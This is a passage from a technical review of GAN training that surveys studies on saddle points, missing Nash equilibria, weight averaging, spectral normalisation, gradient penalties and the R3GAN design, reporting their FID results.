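| Data | Networks | Optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 points from two clusters on a line | one hidden layer of 100 units each | extra-gradient on the full dataset |
| MNIST | DCGAN with a spectrally normalised discriminator | Adam or ExtraAdam |
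| CIFAR-10 | ResNet | Adam or ExtraAdam |

Spectral normalisation rescales each layer's weights to limit how sharply the network's output can change with its input. ExtraAdam combines Adam with the trial step of the extra-gradient method. The measurements used the weights that gave the best samples during each run, not necessarily the final ones.

The gradient norm was small at these points, and the path-angle always had a bump. The Jacobian had eigenvalues with large imaginary parts, so the rotation predicted from two-parameter examples also occurs in networks that generate images. With the non-saturating loss, the eigenvalues clustered near the imaginary axis, while with WGAN-GP they spread further toward the stable side. Berard and colleagues suggest this might explain WGAN-GP's slightly better results.

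In every case Berard and colleagues report, the generator's Hessian had negative eigenvalues, so the generator was at a saddle point of its loss while producing good samples. With the non-saturating loss on CIFAR-10, the discriminator was at a saddle point too. They concluded that training usually finds stable points that are not local Nash equilibria, and questioned whether a good generator needs a Nash equilibrium.

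The evidence against a Nash equilibrium is stronger than the evidence for stability. A single negative eigenvalue of the generator's Hessian rules out a local Nash equilibrium, but stability requires every eigenvalue of the Jacobian to be on the stable side. Berard and colleagues computed only the largest eigenvalues of the Jacobian, so they may have missed smaller unstable ones. They also left Adam out of their main results, partly because it sometimes reached unstable points, as it did on CIFAR-10 with the non-saturating loss. One GAN in the main results also had unstable eigenvalues but performed about as well as the stable ones, so good samples do not seem to require even a stable point.

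The optimiser also affected whether training settled. On the two-cluster data, extra-gradient reached a low gradient norm, while ordinary gradient descent kept fluctuating and did not appear to converge.

An earlier measurement helps explain such failures. In *The Numerics of GANs*, Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger (2017) trained a small GAN on eight narrow clusters arranged in a circle. Both networks had four hidden layers of 16 units. With ordinary simultaneous training, the GAN jumped between the clusters for 20,000 steps without converging, but with the consensus optimisation penalty it converged smoothly. Where it converged, most eigenvalues of the original game were very close to the imaginary axis, so ordinary training there would need a tiny learning rate. The penalty moved these eigenvalues toward the stable side.

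On CIFAR-10, both losses stayed almost constant with consensus optimisation, but they fluctuated strongly with alternating gradient steps and batch normalisation. The Inception Scores still rose at similar rates, and consensus optimisation finished only slightly ahead. Its advantage was larger with one more convolutional layer.

*On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* (2021) confirms the finding about the generator for a spectrally normalised GAN on MNIST, CelebA and CIFAR-10. The generator's Hessian had both positive and negative eigenvalues, and training the generator alone lowered its loss but made its samples worse. *On the Nash equilibrium of moment-matching GANs for stationary Gaussian processes* (2022) describes why GANs can do well at such points as an open problem.

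### Games with no Nash equilibrium

One possible reason is that no Nash equilibrium exists. If the generator can reproduce the data, there is always an equilibrium in which it does so and the discriminator gives every sample the same score. But Farnia and Ozdaglar point out that batch and spectral normalisation restrict the generators used in practice. In their experiments, the estimated divergence between the generated and real data never reached zero.

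Restricting the generator can provably remove every equilibrium. In one example, the data follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ above 1. The generator multiplies standard normal noise by a matrix and adds a shift, but the matrix may not stretch the noise in any direction, so the generated distribution is always too narrow. In this setting, the original GAN with an unrestricted discriminator has no Nash equilibrium, and neither does the one-dimensional Wasserstein GAN.

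The one-dimensional case with σ = 2 shows why. Suppose the generator does as well as it can and produces a standard normal distribution centred on the data. Real samples are more common than generated ones far from the centre, so the optimal discriminator's raw score rises as 3x²/8. The generator cannot spread its samples further, but it can raise their average score by shifting them all left or right. The gradient of its loss with respect to the shift is zero by symmetry, but the loss curves downward in both directions, so this point is the kind of saddle that Berard and colleagues measured. If the discriminator keeps training, it lowers the scores on whichever side the generator moves to, which can push the generator back.

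A GAN can have an equilibrium even if its generator cannot match the data. If the data are less spread out than the noise and the generator may not shrink the noise, the best discriminator gives higher scores near the centre, so shifting the generator's output would not improve its score. Farnia and Ozdaglar proved that in this case the best generator is part of a Nash equilibrium for the Wasserstein GANs they studied.

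They also proposed a weaker equilibrium that lets the discriminator respond when the generator moves. It replaces the value function V with

V_prox(G, D) = max over D′ of { V(G, D′) − (λ/2)·‖D′ − D‖² }

Here D′ is the discriminator's response, and the penalty keeps it close to D. The distance between them depends on how much their slopes differ on real data. A proximal equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this new game. As λ grows without limit, the discriminator can no longer respond, and the definition becomes that of an ordinary Nash equilibrium. At λ = 0 the discriminator responds without restriction, as in the 2014 proof. Under some conditions on the discriminators, the generator closest to the data in Wasserstein distance is part of a proximal equilibrium, even in games that have no Nash equilibrium.

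Farnia and Ozdaglar then repeated their test on the same kinds of trained GANs. In the earlier test, training the generator against a frozen discriminator had destroyed its images. This time they set λ to 0.1 and trained the discriminator for 50 Adam steps after each change in the generator. The objective barely changed, and the images kept their quality. The generator thus seems to depend on a discriminator that adjusts to it, although a smaller λ makes the test easier to pass.

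Training on the proximal objective from the start raised the Inception Score on CIFAR-10 from 5.12 to 5.72 for a spectrally normalised GAN, and from 5.62 to 6.12 for a wider version. The proximal runs used 20 discriminator steps per generator step, compared with 5 in the ordinary runs, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation.

### Averaging the generator's weights

If the weights circle a good point, their average can be closer to it than any of the individual weights. Weight averaging uses this by keeping a running average alongside training:

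average ← β·average + (1 − β)·current weights

The average produces the final samples but does not affect training. In the Dirac-GAN at a learning rate of 0.1, where one cycle takes about 126 steps, the average moves in a smaller circle, with a radius about 90% of the original at β = 0.9, 20% at β = 0.99 and 2% at β = 0.999. The average has to cover at least much of a cycle to help significantly, and it never quite reaches the equilibrium.

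*The Unusual Effectiveness of Averaging in GAN Training* compares this exponential average with a uniform one, which weights all steps after a chosen start equally. The experiments used 32 × 32 images, and each ran at least three times. The mean FIDs were:

| Data and model | No average | Exponential | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, convolutional GAN | 16.84 | 12.56 | 16.59 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet with WGAN-GP | 21.49 | 15.85 | 16.27 |
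| STL-10, convolutional GAN | 22.33 | 19.64 | 26.11 |
| ImageNet, convolutional GAN | 24.59 | 21.83 | 26.77 |

In a separate set of runs on CIFAR-10, FID fell as β increased, from 18.14 without averaging to 17.82 at β = 0.9, 15.64 at 0.99, 13.77 at 0.999 and 12.91 at 0.9999. Unlike most hyperparameters, β takes little compute to tune, because a single training run can maintain averages for several values of β.

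The uniform average did worse because it covered too long a period. On CIFAR-10 its FID gradually worsened as the period grew, which suggests that the generator's weights also drift from one region to another. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) reports that uniform averaging raised the Inception Score but made samples slightly blurrier, which worsened FID.

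These gains alone do not prove that GANs cycle, because averaging also removes noise in ordinary training. *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* (2026) gives a formula for this effect in a model with noisy gradients and no opponent. If the learning rate times the curvature is 0.01 and β is 0.999, averaging removes about 91% of the variance in the weights. A GAN trained on small batches would benefit from this noise reduction even if its weights never cycled.

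A dataset with 16 clusters gives clearer evidence of cycling. Without averaging, the generator repeatedly dropped some clusters and later recovered them while losing others. The averaged generator covered the clusters more evenly and steadily, and its Wasserstein distance from the data was 0.025 instead of 0.042. Averaging also reduced the distance for a GAN with a zero-centred gradient penalty, from 0.036 to 0.025. The weights were evidently still moving, even though this penalty guarantees local convergence under ideal conditions.

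Averaging does not help if training diverges near an equilibrium, because the average diverges too. It also helps little if training cycles around a poor solution, because the average only gets closer to that solution. On STL-10 and ImageNet, averaging improved the scores, but most images remained unrecognisable.

### Training with the average

Most leading GANs now use an averaged generator for their final samples. *Self-Distilling Generative Adversarial Networks* (Nowinowski and Krawiec, 2026) also uses it during training. The method gives the current and averaged generators the same noise vector and adds a penalty, with strength α, on the difference between their images. A pretrained image network usually measures this difference. The penalty's gradient goes only to the current generator.

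The average lags behind the moving weights, so the pull toward it works like friction. Nowinowski and Krawiec proved that any positive α makes the Dirac-GAN locally stable in continuous time. The proof does not cover larger networks or give a safe learning rate for finite steps.

They tested the method on faces (FFHQ), churches (LSUN Church) and ImageNet. Both versions in each comparison produced their final samples with an averaged generator, so any gain comes on top of ordinary weight averaging:

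| Model and data | FID, ordinary training | FID, with self-distillation | FID in the original paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2-ADA, faces | 4.00 | 3.50 | 4.30 |
| ProjectedGAN, faces | 3.90 | 3.15 | 3.39 |
| StyleNAT, faces | 2.17 | 2.27 | 2.05 |
| StyleGAN2-ADA, churches | 4.60 | 4.16 | not given |
| ProjectedGAN, churches | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.59 |
| StyleGAN-XL, ImageNet | 2.24 | 2.02 | 1.51 |

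Self-distillation improved five of the six reproduced models, but it beat the score in the model's original paper in only two cases. The sixth model, StyleNAT, got slightly worse, and its ordinary version took the lead only after the learning rate began to fall. A falling learning rate also reduces fluctuations, so self-distillation may help less at that point.

The method increased training time by 59% for StyleGAN2-ADA and 51% for ProjectedGAN. However, with it ProjectedGAN needed only about 32% as many training images to match the ordinary version's FID on faces, so it reached that FID in roughly half the time. Nowinowski and Krawiec also tried nine combinations of α and the averaging period for ProjectedGAN. All nine gave a better FID (2.74 to 3.57) than the ordinary version's 3.90, so the benefit did not depend on one precise setting.

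They also generated images from the same noise vectors at checkpoints between 20% and 100% of training. With ordinary StyleGAN2-ADA training, the same noise vector produced faces with very different features at different checkpoints. Self-distillation reduced the average perceptual distance between checkpoints from 0.375 to 0.295. The images kept changing under both methods, so neither generator had settled over this period, though some of the change may be ordinary improvement.

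### Evidence from recent GANs

Most direct measurements of curvature come from small networks trained before 2022. No one appears to have published both players' curvature and the joint spectrum for a large GAN from 2025 or 2026. *Limited Memory LRSGA Optimizer to Competitive Optimization* (Foglia, Pisani and Colao, 2025) revisited the spectral approach with a method that counteracts rotation, but it also used MNIST and a similar dataset of clothing images. The method lowered FID by up to 30% compared with Adam.

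*UCD* (Xia, Xue and colleagues, 2025) provides a more indirect measurement for larger GANs, which are based on R3GAN and generate 64 × 64 ImageNet images of a requested class. The discriminator receives both an image and a class label, so one can try every label with the same image and compare the scores. Xia and colleagues argue that near a Nash equilibrium the correct label should score highest. In their baseline, it was among the top 3 of 1,000 labels only about 10% of the time and among the top 10 about 20% of the time.

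These numbers are weak evidence about equilibrium. The discriminator trains on real images with their correct labels and generated images with the requested labels, so it is never directly trained to score a real cat labelled as a truck. At a perfect equilibrium the generator never makes such a pair either, so the formula for its optimal score becomes 0/0. Xia and colleagues raised the accuracy by explicitly training the discriminator to classify images, which would raise it even if the GAN came no closer to equilibrium. The change was still useful in practice, since their best model reached an FID of 1.47.

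*Continuous-Time Analysis of Heavy Ball Momentum in Min-Max Games* (2025) tracks the average slope that GANs encounter during training. Runs with lower average slopes had lower FIDs, which agrees with Feng and colleagues' findings for Adam. The average slope helps compare optimiser settings, but the weights can still be moving when it is low.

Measuring curvature directly takes a lot of computation and memory. For two networks with 10 million weights in total, the Jacobian has 100 trillion entries. Berard and colleagues avoided storing it by multiplying it by one vector at a time, but this gives only some of the eigenvalues, and they estimated those from a subset of the data. Signals that are easier to compute are ambiguous. Noise from small batches can keep the gradient norm above zero even around a stable point, and samples can keep changing because training is cycling, drifting or still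 improving. No available metric reliably detects non-convergence in a high-dimensional GAN, so it remains unknown whether the largest successful GANs reach stable points or only pass through regions where the samples are good.

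## Controlled experiments on losses, penalties and architectures

On difficult data, a GAN often trains only if something limits how steeply the discriminator's score can change with its input. In experiments that vary one design choice at a time, switching between the common losses or architectures usually matters less once such a limit is in place. One exception is a loss that scores real and generated samples in pairs, which prevented mode collapse in a test described below. All these experiments measure sample quality, so they show what produces a quality plateau, not whether the weights settle.

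### The DCGAN rules

Early attempts to build GANs from convolutional networks mostly failed. Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, reported that "extensive model exploration" had led them to a family of architectures that trained stably on several datasets. They called the design DCGAN and summarised it in five rules:

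- Change the image size with convolutions that the network learns, instead of fixed pooling operations.
- Use batch normalisation in both networks.
- Remove fully connected hidden layers.
- In the generator, use ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, except for a tanh function at the output.
- In the discriminator, use leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of removing them.

Radford and colleagues found batch normalisation critical for deep generators, which otherwise tended to map all noise vectors to a single point. But applying it to every layer made the samples oscillate, so they left it out of the generator's output layer and the discriminator's input layer. Adam's suggested learning rate of 0.001 was too high, so they used 0.0002. Training also oscillated with Adam's usual β1 of 0.9, and lowering β1 to 0.5 helped to stabilise it. Even with these changes, some filters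 occasionally collapsed into a single oscillating mode during longer training.

The DCGAN rules come from what worked for three experienced practitioners, who gave no scores for networks that break one rule at a time. *On Convergence and Stability of GANs* (2017) came closer to such a test by removing DCGAN's stabilising parts. One version had no batch normalisation and the same number of filters in every generator layer, another replaced the convolutional generator with four fully connected layers of 512 units, and a third used tanh throughout. Ordinary training failed on all three, while training with a penalty on the discriminator's slope near the real data stayed stable. The DCGAN rules therefore seem to be one way of keeping training stable, and a penalty can replace at least some of them.

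### A gradient penalty on random architectures

Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, tested this idea on a much larger set of networks. Their method, WGAN-GP, replaces the weight clipping of the original Wasserstein GAN. With clipping, the gradients in a 12-layer critic grew or shrank exponentially from layer to layer at all three clipping thresholds they tried. Clipping also pushed the weights to both ends of the allowed range, and the critic learned only very simple functions.

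WGAN-GP instead adds a cost to the critic's loss:

1. Take a real image x and a generated image x̃, draw a random number ε between 0 and 1, and form the blend x̂ = εx + (1 − ε)x̃.
2. Compute the gradient of the critic's score with respect to the pixels of x̂.
3. Add 10·(‖gradient‖ − 1)² to the loss.

The target slope of 1 comes from the theory of the Wasserstein distance. When real and generated points are matched so that probability moves the least total distance, the best critic has a slope of exactly 1 along the straight line between each matched pair. Finding these matches takes a lot of computation, so WGAN-GP pairs images at random.

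For the test, Gulrajani and colleagues randomly varied DCGAN's activation functions, depth, normalisation and number of filters. They drew 200 of the 9,216 possible combinations and trained each for 100,000 generator steps on ImageNet pictures reduced to 32 × 32 pixels, once with the standard GAN loss and once with WGAN-GP. The number of architectures that exceeded a given Inception Score was:

| Score to exceed | Standard GAN | WGAN-GP | Neither |
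|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 111 | 198 | 1 |
| 5 | 42 | 189 | 11 |
| 7 | 6 | 109 | 90 |
| 8 | 1 | 34 | 165 |

An ordinary DCGAN scored 7.24, so a score above 7 is close to what a carefully designed network achieved at the time. More than half of the random designs scored above 7 with WGAN-GP, compared with 3% with the standard GAN.

A second test used bedroom images and seven architectures, including DCGAN, a version without normalisation and a pair of 101-layer networks. Only WGAN-GP trained all seven with one set of hyperparameters. With the standard loss, weight clipping or a least-squares loss, some architectures became unstable or suffered mode collapse.

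The penalty helped much less when the architecture already worked. Gulrajani and colleagues found that, with equivalent architectures, the penalty and the standard loss gave samples of comparable quality. On CIFAR-10, WGAN-GP took longer than DCGAN to reach about the same score, but then fluctuated less. The method improved images indirectly, by allowing them to try larger networks that they could not train with the standard loss.

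However, the comparison varied more than the penalty. The standard GAN used a learning rate of 0.0002 with β1 = 0.5 and β2 = 0.999, while WGAN-GP used 0.0001 with β1 = 0 and β2 = 0.9. WGAN-GP also had a different loss, used layer normalisation where the standard discriminator had batch normalisation, and by default updates the critic five times per generator step. Momentum alone could matter a great deal, as Feng and colleagues found when they varied β1. The 200 architectures are not a neutral sample either, since Gulrajani and colleagues said they had designed the set to show where their method succeeds. The large gap is good evidence that the full WGAN-GP setup is robust, but it does not show how much of that robustness comes from the penalty.

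These successes came from WGAN-GP, which provably need not converge, even in the two-parameter Dirac-GAN. The proof is compatible with the experiment because it concerns whether the parameters converge, while the experiment counted runs that reached a certain sample quality. Mescheder and colleagues acknowledged WGAN-GP's practical success and left explaining it to future research.

### Spectral normalisation

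A penalty limits the discriminator's slope only at the points where it is measured, and those points move as the generator changes. In *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018) proposed limiting the slope everywhere by rescaling the discriminator's weights.

A layer of the discriminator multiplies its input h by a weight matrix W. The most that this can stretch any input is the largest singular value of W:

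σ(W) = max over h ≠ 0 of ‖Wh‖ / ‖h‖

Spectral normalisation divides a layer's weight matrix W by its largest singular value, σ(W). If the singular values are 3 and 0.5, for example, they become 1 and about 0.17. The layer can no longer stretch any input, but its relative scaling of different directions is unchanged.

Common activation functions such as ReLU and leaky ReLU do not stretch distances either, so the slope of the whole network is at most the product of the layers' largest singular values. Three layers with values of 3, 2 and 4 could produce a slope of up to 24. Normalisation sets each value to 1, which lowers the limit to 1. If a real and a generated image are 0.1 apart, their raw scores can then differ by at most 0.1, and their probabilities of being real by at most 0.025. This prevents the discriminator from confidently separating almost identical images, which would otherwise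 make the generator's gradient vanish or become erratic.

Computing σ(W) exactly at every step would be slow, so Miyato and colleagues estimated it by power iteration:

1. Keep a vector u for each layer, starting from random values.
2. Compute v = Wᵀu and rescale it to length 1. Then compute u = Wv and rescale that too.
3. Use uᵀWv as the estimate of σ(W).

Each repetition strengthens the direction that W stretches most relative to all others. Because each update changes the weights only a little, one repetition per update is enough if u carries over from the previous update. Miyato and colleagues measured largest singular values between about 1 and 1.05 in the normalised layers.

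Weight normalisation and weight clipping can make the discriminator too simple. Weight normalisation fixes the sum of a layer's squared singular values, so a layer responds most strongly when a single singular value makes up the whole sum, and it then ignores all but one direction in its input. Miyato and colleagues found that a few large singular values dominated most layers of discriminators trained with either method. With spectral normalisation, the singular values were more evenly spread, so the discriminator could use more features to tell real images from generated ones.

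They tested the method with six settings of Adam. Three came from earlier papers, and the other three had a learning rate of 0.001, five to ten times higher. WGAN-GP failed to produce good models at the high learning rates on both CIFAR-10 and STL-10, whereas spectral normalisation was relatively robust. With every method at its best setting, the FIDs on CIFAR-10 were:

| Method | FID |
|---|---|
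| Batch normalisation | 56.3 |
| Weight clipping | 42.6 |
| WGAN-GP | 40.2 |
| Standard loss with the WGAN-GP penalty | 37.7 |
| Weight normalisation | 34.7 |
| Spectral normalisation | 29.3 |
| Orthonormal regularisation | 29.0 |

Orthonormal regularisation, which pushes all singular values of a layer towards 1, was also better on STL-10 (46.7 against 53.1). On ImageNet with 1,000 classes at 128 × 128 pixels, its Inception Score levelled off after about 20,000 iterations, while that of the spectrally normalised GAN kept improving. GANs with no normalisation, or with layer normalisation, collapsed at the start of training on ImageNet and produced no meaningful images.

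Spectral normalisation caps the discriminator's slope but does not pull it towards zero, so it does not provide the damping that the local convergence theorems for R1 and R2 rely on. The Dirac-GAN is an extreme case because its discriminator has a single weight ψ, whose largest singular value is |ψ|, so the normalised slope is always 1 or −1 and never reaches the correct value of 0. A deeper discriminator can still become flat, but the normalisation does not push it to. The method's practical success is therefore further evidence that good samples do not require the conditions of those theorems.

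### Varying one component at a time

Researchers who test their own method may tune it more carefully than its rivals. In *A Large-Scale Study on Regularization and Normalization in GANs*, Kurach, Lucic and colleagues (2018) compared existing methods under a common procedure. They first varied the normalisation or penalty while keeping the loss and architecture fixed, then varied the loss, and then the architecture. They used the same hyperparameter ranges for every method, testing 24 combinations from the literature and up to 240 more chosen by an automatic search. For each of the 24 combinations, they trained from five random starts and reported the median FID.

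The best of the 24 combinations gave these results, with the non-saturating loss:

| Data and architecture | No regulariser | Best normalisation | Best with a gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 29.75 | 26.66 | 26.23 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 31.40 | 23.57 | 22.98 |
| Faces (CelebA-HQ), convolutional | 66.42 | 31.14 | 31.13 |
| Faces (CelebA-HQ), ResNet | 43.73 | 32.46 | 29.13* |
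| Bedrooms, convolutional | 180.36 | 63.46 | 66.58 |
| Bedrooms, ResNet | 160.97 | 70.30 | 55.72* |

\* One run only.

Spectral normalisation performed best in every row except the ResNet on faces, where layer normalisation did. Some entries in the last column combine a penalty with a normalisation, and all of them had more settings to choose from, because the penalty strength was an extra hyperparameter.

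A regulariser can be necessary for training to work on one dataset and only improve the images on another. On CIFAR-10, the convolutional GAN did almost as well without one. On the bedroom images, its FID without one was 180, which suggests that training had failed. Testing only on CIFAR-10 could therefore lead to the conclusion that regularisation only improves the images.

However, limiting the slope did not make training reliable. Kurach and colleagues found that neither the gradient penalty nor spectral normalisation fully solved the stability problem, and that the right penalty strength was hard to find. For the spectrally normalised ResNet on bedrooms, the median score of five runs was 70.30 and the best was 48.88, although the runs differed only in their random start. They preferred spectral normalisation as a default because it needed less computation and had no strength to tune.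 Adding a penalty to it often helped a little more but took considerably more computation.

The choice of loss mattered less. Kurach and colleagues compared the non-saturating loss with the Wasserstein loss and a least-squares loss, which trains the discriminator to output 1 for real images and 0 for generated ones. They found that spectral normalisation improved quality with all three, and recommended the non-saturating loss from 2014 as sufficiently stable. The two architectures also performed comparably. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, six small changes to the ResNet design had only minor effects, except for one that reduced the discriminator's first block to three channels.

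The study did not test the zero-centred penalties R1 and R2, so its conclusions about gradient penalties apply only to those of WGAN-GP and a similar earlier method. It also reports that papers compute FID in different ways, which can change the score by more than 10%. Many of the small differences in FID between published GANs fall within that margin.

### Scoring images in pairs

The losses in Kurach and colleagues' study all score real and generated images separately. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2018), in *The relativistic discriminator*, proposed scoring them relative to each other. With s for the discriminator's raw score and L for the logistic function, the paired losses are:

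discriminator's loss = −E[log L(s(x) − s(G(z)))]

generator's loss = −E[log L(s(G(z)) − s(x))]

The discriminator now estimates the probability that a given real image is more realistic than a given generated one. Suppose a real image has a raw score of 8 and a generated image has 7. An ordinary discriminator gives each a probability above 99.9% of being real, although it always receives equal numbers of real and generated images. The paired version gives a 73% probability that the real image is more realistic, so it keeps learning from real images even when their scores are already high.

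On CIFAR-10 the paired loss was not clearly better. After 100,000 generator steps, the FIDs were:

| Setup | Standard loss | Paired loss |
|---|---|---|
| DCGAN's optimiser settings | 40.64 | 36.61 |
| WGAN-GP's optimiser settings | 41.32 | 55.29 |
| Learning rate of 0.001 | 154.20 | 50.95 |
| β1 and β2 both 0.9 | 35.29 | 45.12 |
| No batch normalisation | 35.54 | 37.11 |
| Tanh throughout | 59.17 | 77.21 |

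The first two setups used spectral normalisation in the discriminator. When Jolicoeur-Martineau added the WGAN-GP penalty to the paired loss in the first setup, the FID fell to 25.60, the best result in that setup.

The paired loss had a clearer advantage on about 9,000 pictures of cats at 64 × 64 pixels. With the standard loss, the FID was 17.50 after 30,000 steps, 310.56 after 40,000 and 27.72 after 50,000. With the paired loss, it stayed between 19.03 and 42.05 at all nine checkpoints, and adding the penalty narrowed that range to between 16.41 and 22.34. The best checkpoint with the standard loss (16.56) was still better than any with the paired loss alone, so someone who saved the weights at that point would have seen no benefit from pairing alone. Every result comes from a single random start, which Jolicoeur-Martineau acknowledged as a limitation. Given how much random starts affected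 the results of Kurach and colleagues, the smaller differences are inconclusive.

### Combining the paired loss with R1 and R2

In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) set out to show that GANs are not inherently hard to train. Their model, R3GAN, combines the paired loss with both zero-centred penalties, R1 on real images and R2 on generated ones. They used the paired loss to prevent mode collapse, because Sun and colleagues had shown that it removes bad basins from the loss landscape. They added the penalties to stop the networks from circling or diverging.

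Huang and colleagues proved that the paired loss with R1 or R2 has the same kind of local convergence guarantee that Mescheder and colleagues had established for the standard loss. The only condition that changes is that the discriminator's score around the data at equilibrium may be any constant instead of zero, because the paired loss depends only on differences between scores.

They tested the combination on Stacked MNIST, a dataset in which each image combines three handwritten digits. This gives 1,000 equally common combinations, or modes, and a separately trained classifier can count how many of them a generator produces. Both networks were small ResNets without normalisation layers. The results were:

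| Loss | Penalties | Modes produced | KL divergence from equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | R1 | diverged early | – |
| Paired | R1 | diverged early | – |
| Standard | R1 and R2 | 693 | 0.927 |
| Paired | R1 and R2 | 1,000 | 0.078 |

This design separates the effect of the R2 penalty from that of the loss unusually well. Training failed without R2 under either loss. With both penalties in place, switching to the paired loss raised coverage from 693 to all 1,000 modes.

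Strengthening R1 could not replace R2. With the paired loss and R1 alone, training stayed unstable as Huang and colleagues varied γ from 0.1 to 100, although their theorem holds with R1 alone. They attribute the failure to starting far from equilibrium, where the theorem does not apply. Early in training, generated images are far from real ones, and a powerful discriminator can be flat around the real images and very steep around the generated ones. In the runs that diverged, the discriminator's gradient on generated images exploded. This problem cannot arise in the Dirac-GAN, because its discriminator has a single weight that sets the same slope everywhere.

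But R1 alone is enough in other settings, including the image experiments of Mescheder and colleagues and StyleGAN, a widely used series of face generators. The Stacked MNIST result shows that R1 can fail far from equilibrium, not that it usually does. Huang and colleagues did not report results for R2 alone. They also gave no error bars because their experiments took too long to repeat, but a gap of 307 modes is unlikely to be chance.

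To save computation, some GANs apply the penalty only once every several batches. How well this works depends on the dataset. When Huang and colleagues applied R1 and R2 once every eight batches, FID got slightly worse on faces and CIFAR-10, but training failed completely on Stacked MNIST and several two-dimensional toy datasets.

### From StyleGAN2 to R3GAN

In the larger experiment, Huang and colleagues started from StyleGAN2 and changed it in stages. They trained each version on 256 × 256 face images from FFHQ until the discriminator had processed 5 million real images. Each network had roughly 19 to 25 million weights.

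| Version | FID |
|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 7.52 |
| StyleGAN2 without its special features | 12.46 |
| With the paired loss, R1 and R2 | 11.65 |
| With a ResNet design in both networks | 9.95 |
| With grouped convolutions | 7.51 |
| With inverted bottlenecks (the final design) | 7.05 |

The second version omitted StyleGAN2's method of controlling image style and several tricks for stability and variety. One of these gives the discriminator a measure of how much the images in a batch differ, so that it can detect mode collapse. Training remained stable with the standard loss and the R1 penalty, but the images were worse.

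The new loss improved FID by only 0.81, while the architecture changes improved it by 4.60. A ResNet adds each block's input to its output, which makes deep networks easier to train. Grouped convolutions process the channels in small groups, which saves computation that can be used for wider layers. Inverted bottlenecks make these grouped layers even wider with about the same number of weights.

Huang and colleagues argue that the stable loss made the new architecture possible. Their results are compatible with this claim but do not test it, because the sequence does not include the modern architecture with the old loss. The old loss was already stable on this dataset, and the architecture may have improved the images even without the new loss.

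The final design reverses much of the advice that DCGAN had established ten years earlier. Huang and colleagues also reported what happens when one departs from their choices:

| Design choice | DCGAN | R3GAN | Effect of departing from R3GAN's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope penalty | none | R1 and R2 | training often fails |
| Momentum (β1) | 0.5 | 0 | training often fails |
| Normalisation layers | batch normalisation in both networks | none | training often fails |
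| Changing the image size | learned convolutions | bilinear interpolation | worse images |
| Activation functions | ReLU and tanh in the generator | leaky ReLU, no tanh | worse images |

The paper describes a convergent loss with R1 as the essential choice in the first row, and pairs the lack of momentum with a small learning rate in the second. It reports these effects as experience with StyleGAN-type networks, without a score for each departure, so the table is weaker evidence than the Stacked MNIST test.

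The most striking reversal is that R3GAN omits batch normalisation, which Radford and colleagues had found critical. It had helped them partly by compensating for poor initial weights. R3GAN instead initialises the last layer of each residual block to zero and scales down the initial weights of the others, which keeps signals from growing as they pass through the network. Batch normalisation can also destabilise a design like R3GAN, because it makes each image's score depend on the rest of the batch, whereas R1, R2 and the paired loss rely on the discriminator scoring each image independently.

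The rules therefore do not cover all GANs. Huang and colleagues concede that early GANs may succeed without a slope penalty and with normalisation layers, possibly because they reach a different kind of stable solution. Kurach and colleagues also found that layer normalisation helped on faces, which conflicts with the advice to avoid normalisation layers, although Huang and colleagues found no gain in FID or stability when they tried the related group normalisation in R3GAN.

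### How much tuning R3GAN still needs

Huang and colleagues describe R3GAN as a GAN that works without tricks. The FIDs in the staged comparison support this, because the versions inherited most of StyleGAN2's training settings and the final design still scored better than StyleGAN2, with 7.05 against 7.52. The main setting that changed was the learning rate, which had to fall from 0.0025 to 0.00005 once they removed a StyleGAN2 feature that rescales the weights.

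The headline results come from longer training with settings that Huang and colleagues optimised. On the same faces, R3GAN reached an FID of 2.75, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2, after 200 million images instead of 5 million. It also scored 1.96 on CIFAR-10 and 2.09 on ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels. Over the first 8% to 20% of these runs, several settings changed gradually:

| Setting | CIFAR-10 | Faces, 256 × 256 | ImageNet, 64 × 64 |
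|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.0002 → 0.00005 | 0.0002 → 0.00005 | 0.0002 → 0.00005 |
| β2 | 0.9 → 0.99 | 0.9 → 0.99 | 0.9 → 0.99 |
| Penalty strength γ | 0.05 → 0.005 | 150 → 15 | 1 → 0.1 |
| Half-life of weight averaging (million images) | 0 → 5 | 0 → 0.5 | 0 → 50 |
| Probability of altering training images | 0 → 0.55 | 0 → 0.3 | 0 → 0.4 |
| Batch size (constant) | 512 | 256 | 4,096 |

Some of these schedules are meant to make early training easier. Huang and colleagues started with a large γ because real and generated images are far apart at that stage, and they called a low initial β2 crucial for the high initial learning rate. They did not report how the final models perform without the schedules. A β2 of 0.999, which is common for other networks, caused stability problems on ImageNet. A standard 16-bit number format severely impaired training, but another 16-bit format with a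 wider range worked.

The learning rate and β2 followed the same schedule on all five image datasets, which suggests that they need little adjustment. The penalty strength γ needs much more, as its final value was 3,000 times as high for the large faces as for CIFAR-10. Image size explains some of that difference. If an image is enlarged eightfold in each direction and the discriminator's output stays the same, the squared slope with respect to the pixels falls by a factor of about 64, so γ has to rise by the same factor to have the same effect. This leaves a factor of nearly 50 that image size doesn't explain. Even among the datasets of 32 × 32 images, the final γ ranged from 0.005 on CIFAR-10 to 0.1 on Stacked MNIST.

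R3GAN thus does without most of StyleGAN2's special components, but anyone applying it to new data still has to find a suitable γ by experiment, because the local convergence theorem holds for any positive value.

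## Hyperparameter searches and how much they explain

Trying many hyperparameter settings and keeping the best model can improve a GAN more than changing its loss function. But a successful search shows only that the GAN can produce good samples, and publishing just the best model hides how often training failed. Searching also cannot help if none of the available settings is stable.

### Seven losses with equal search budgets

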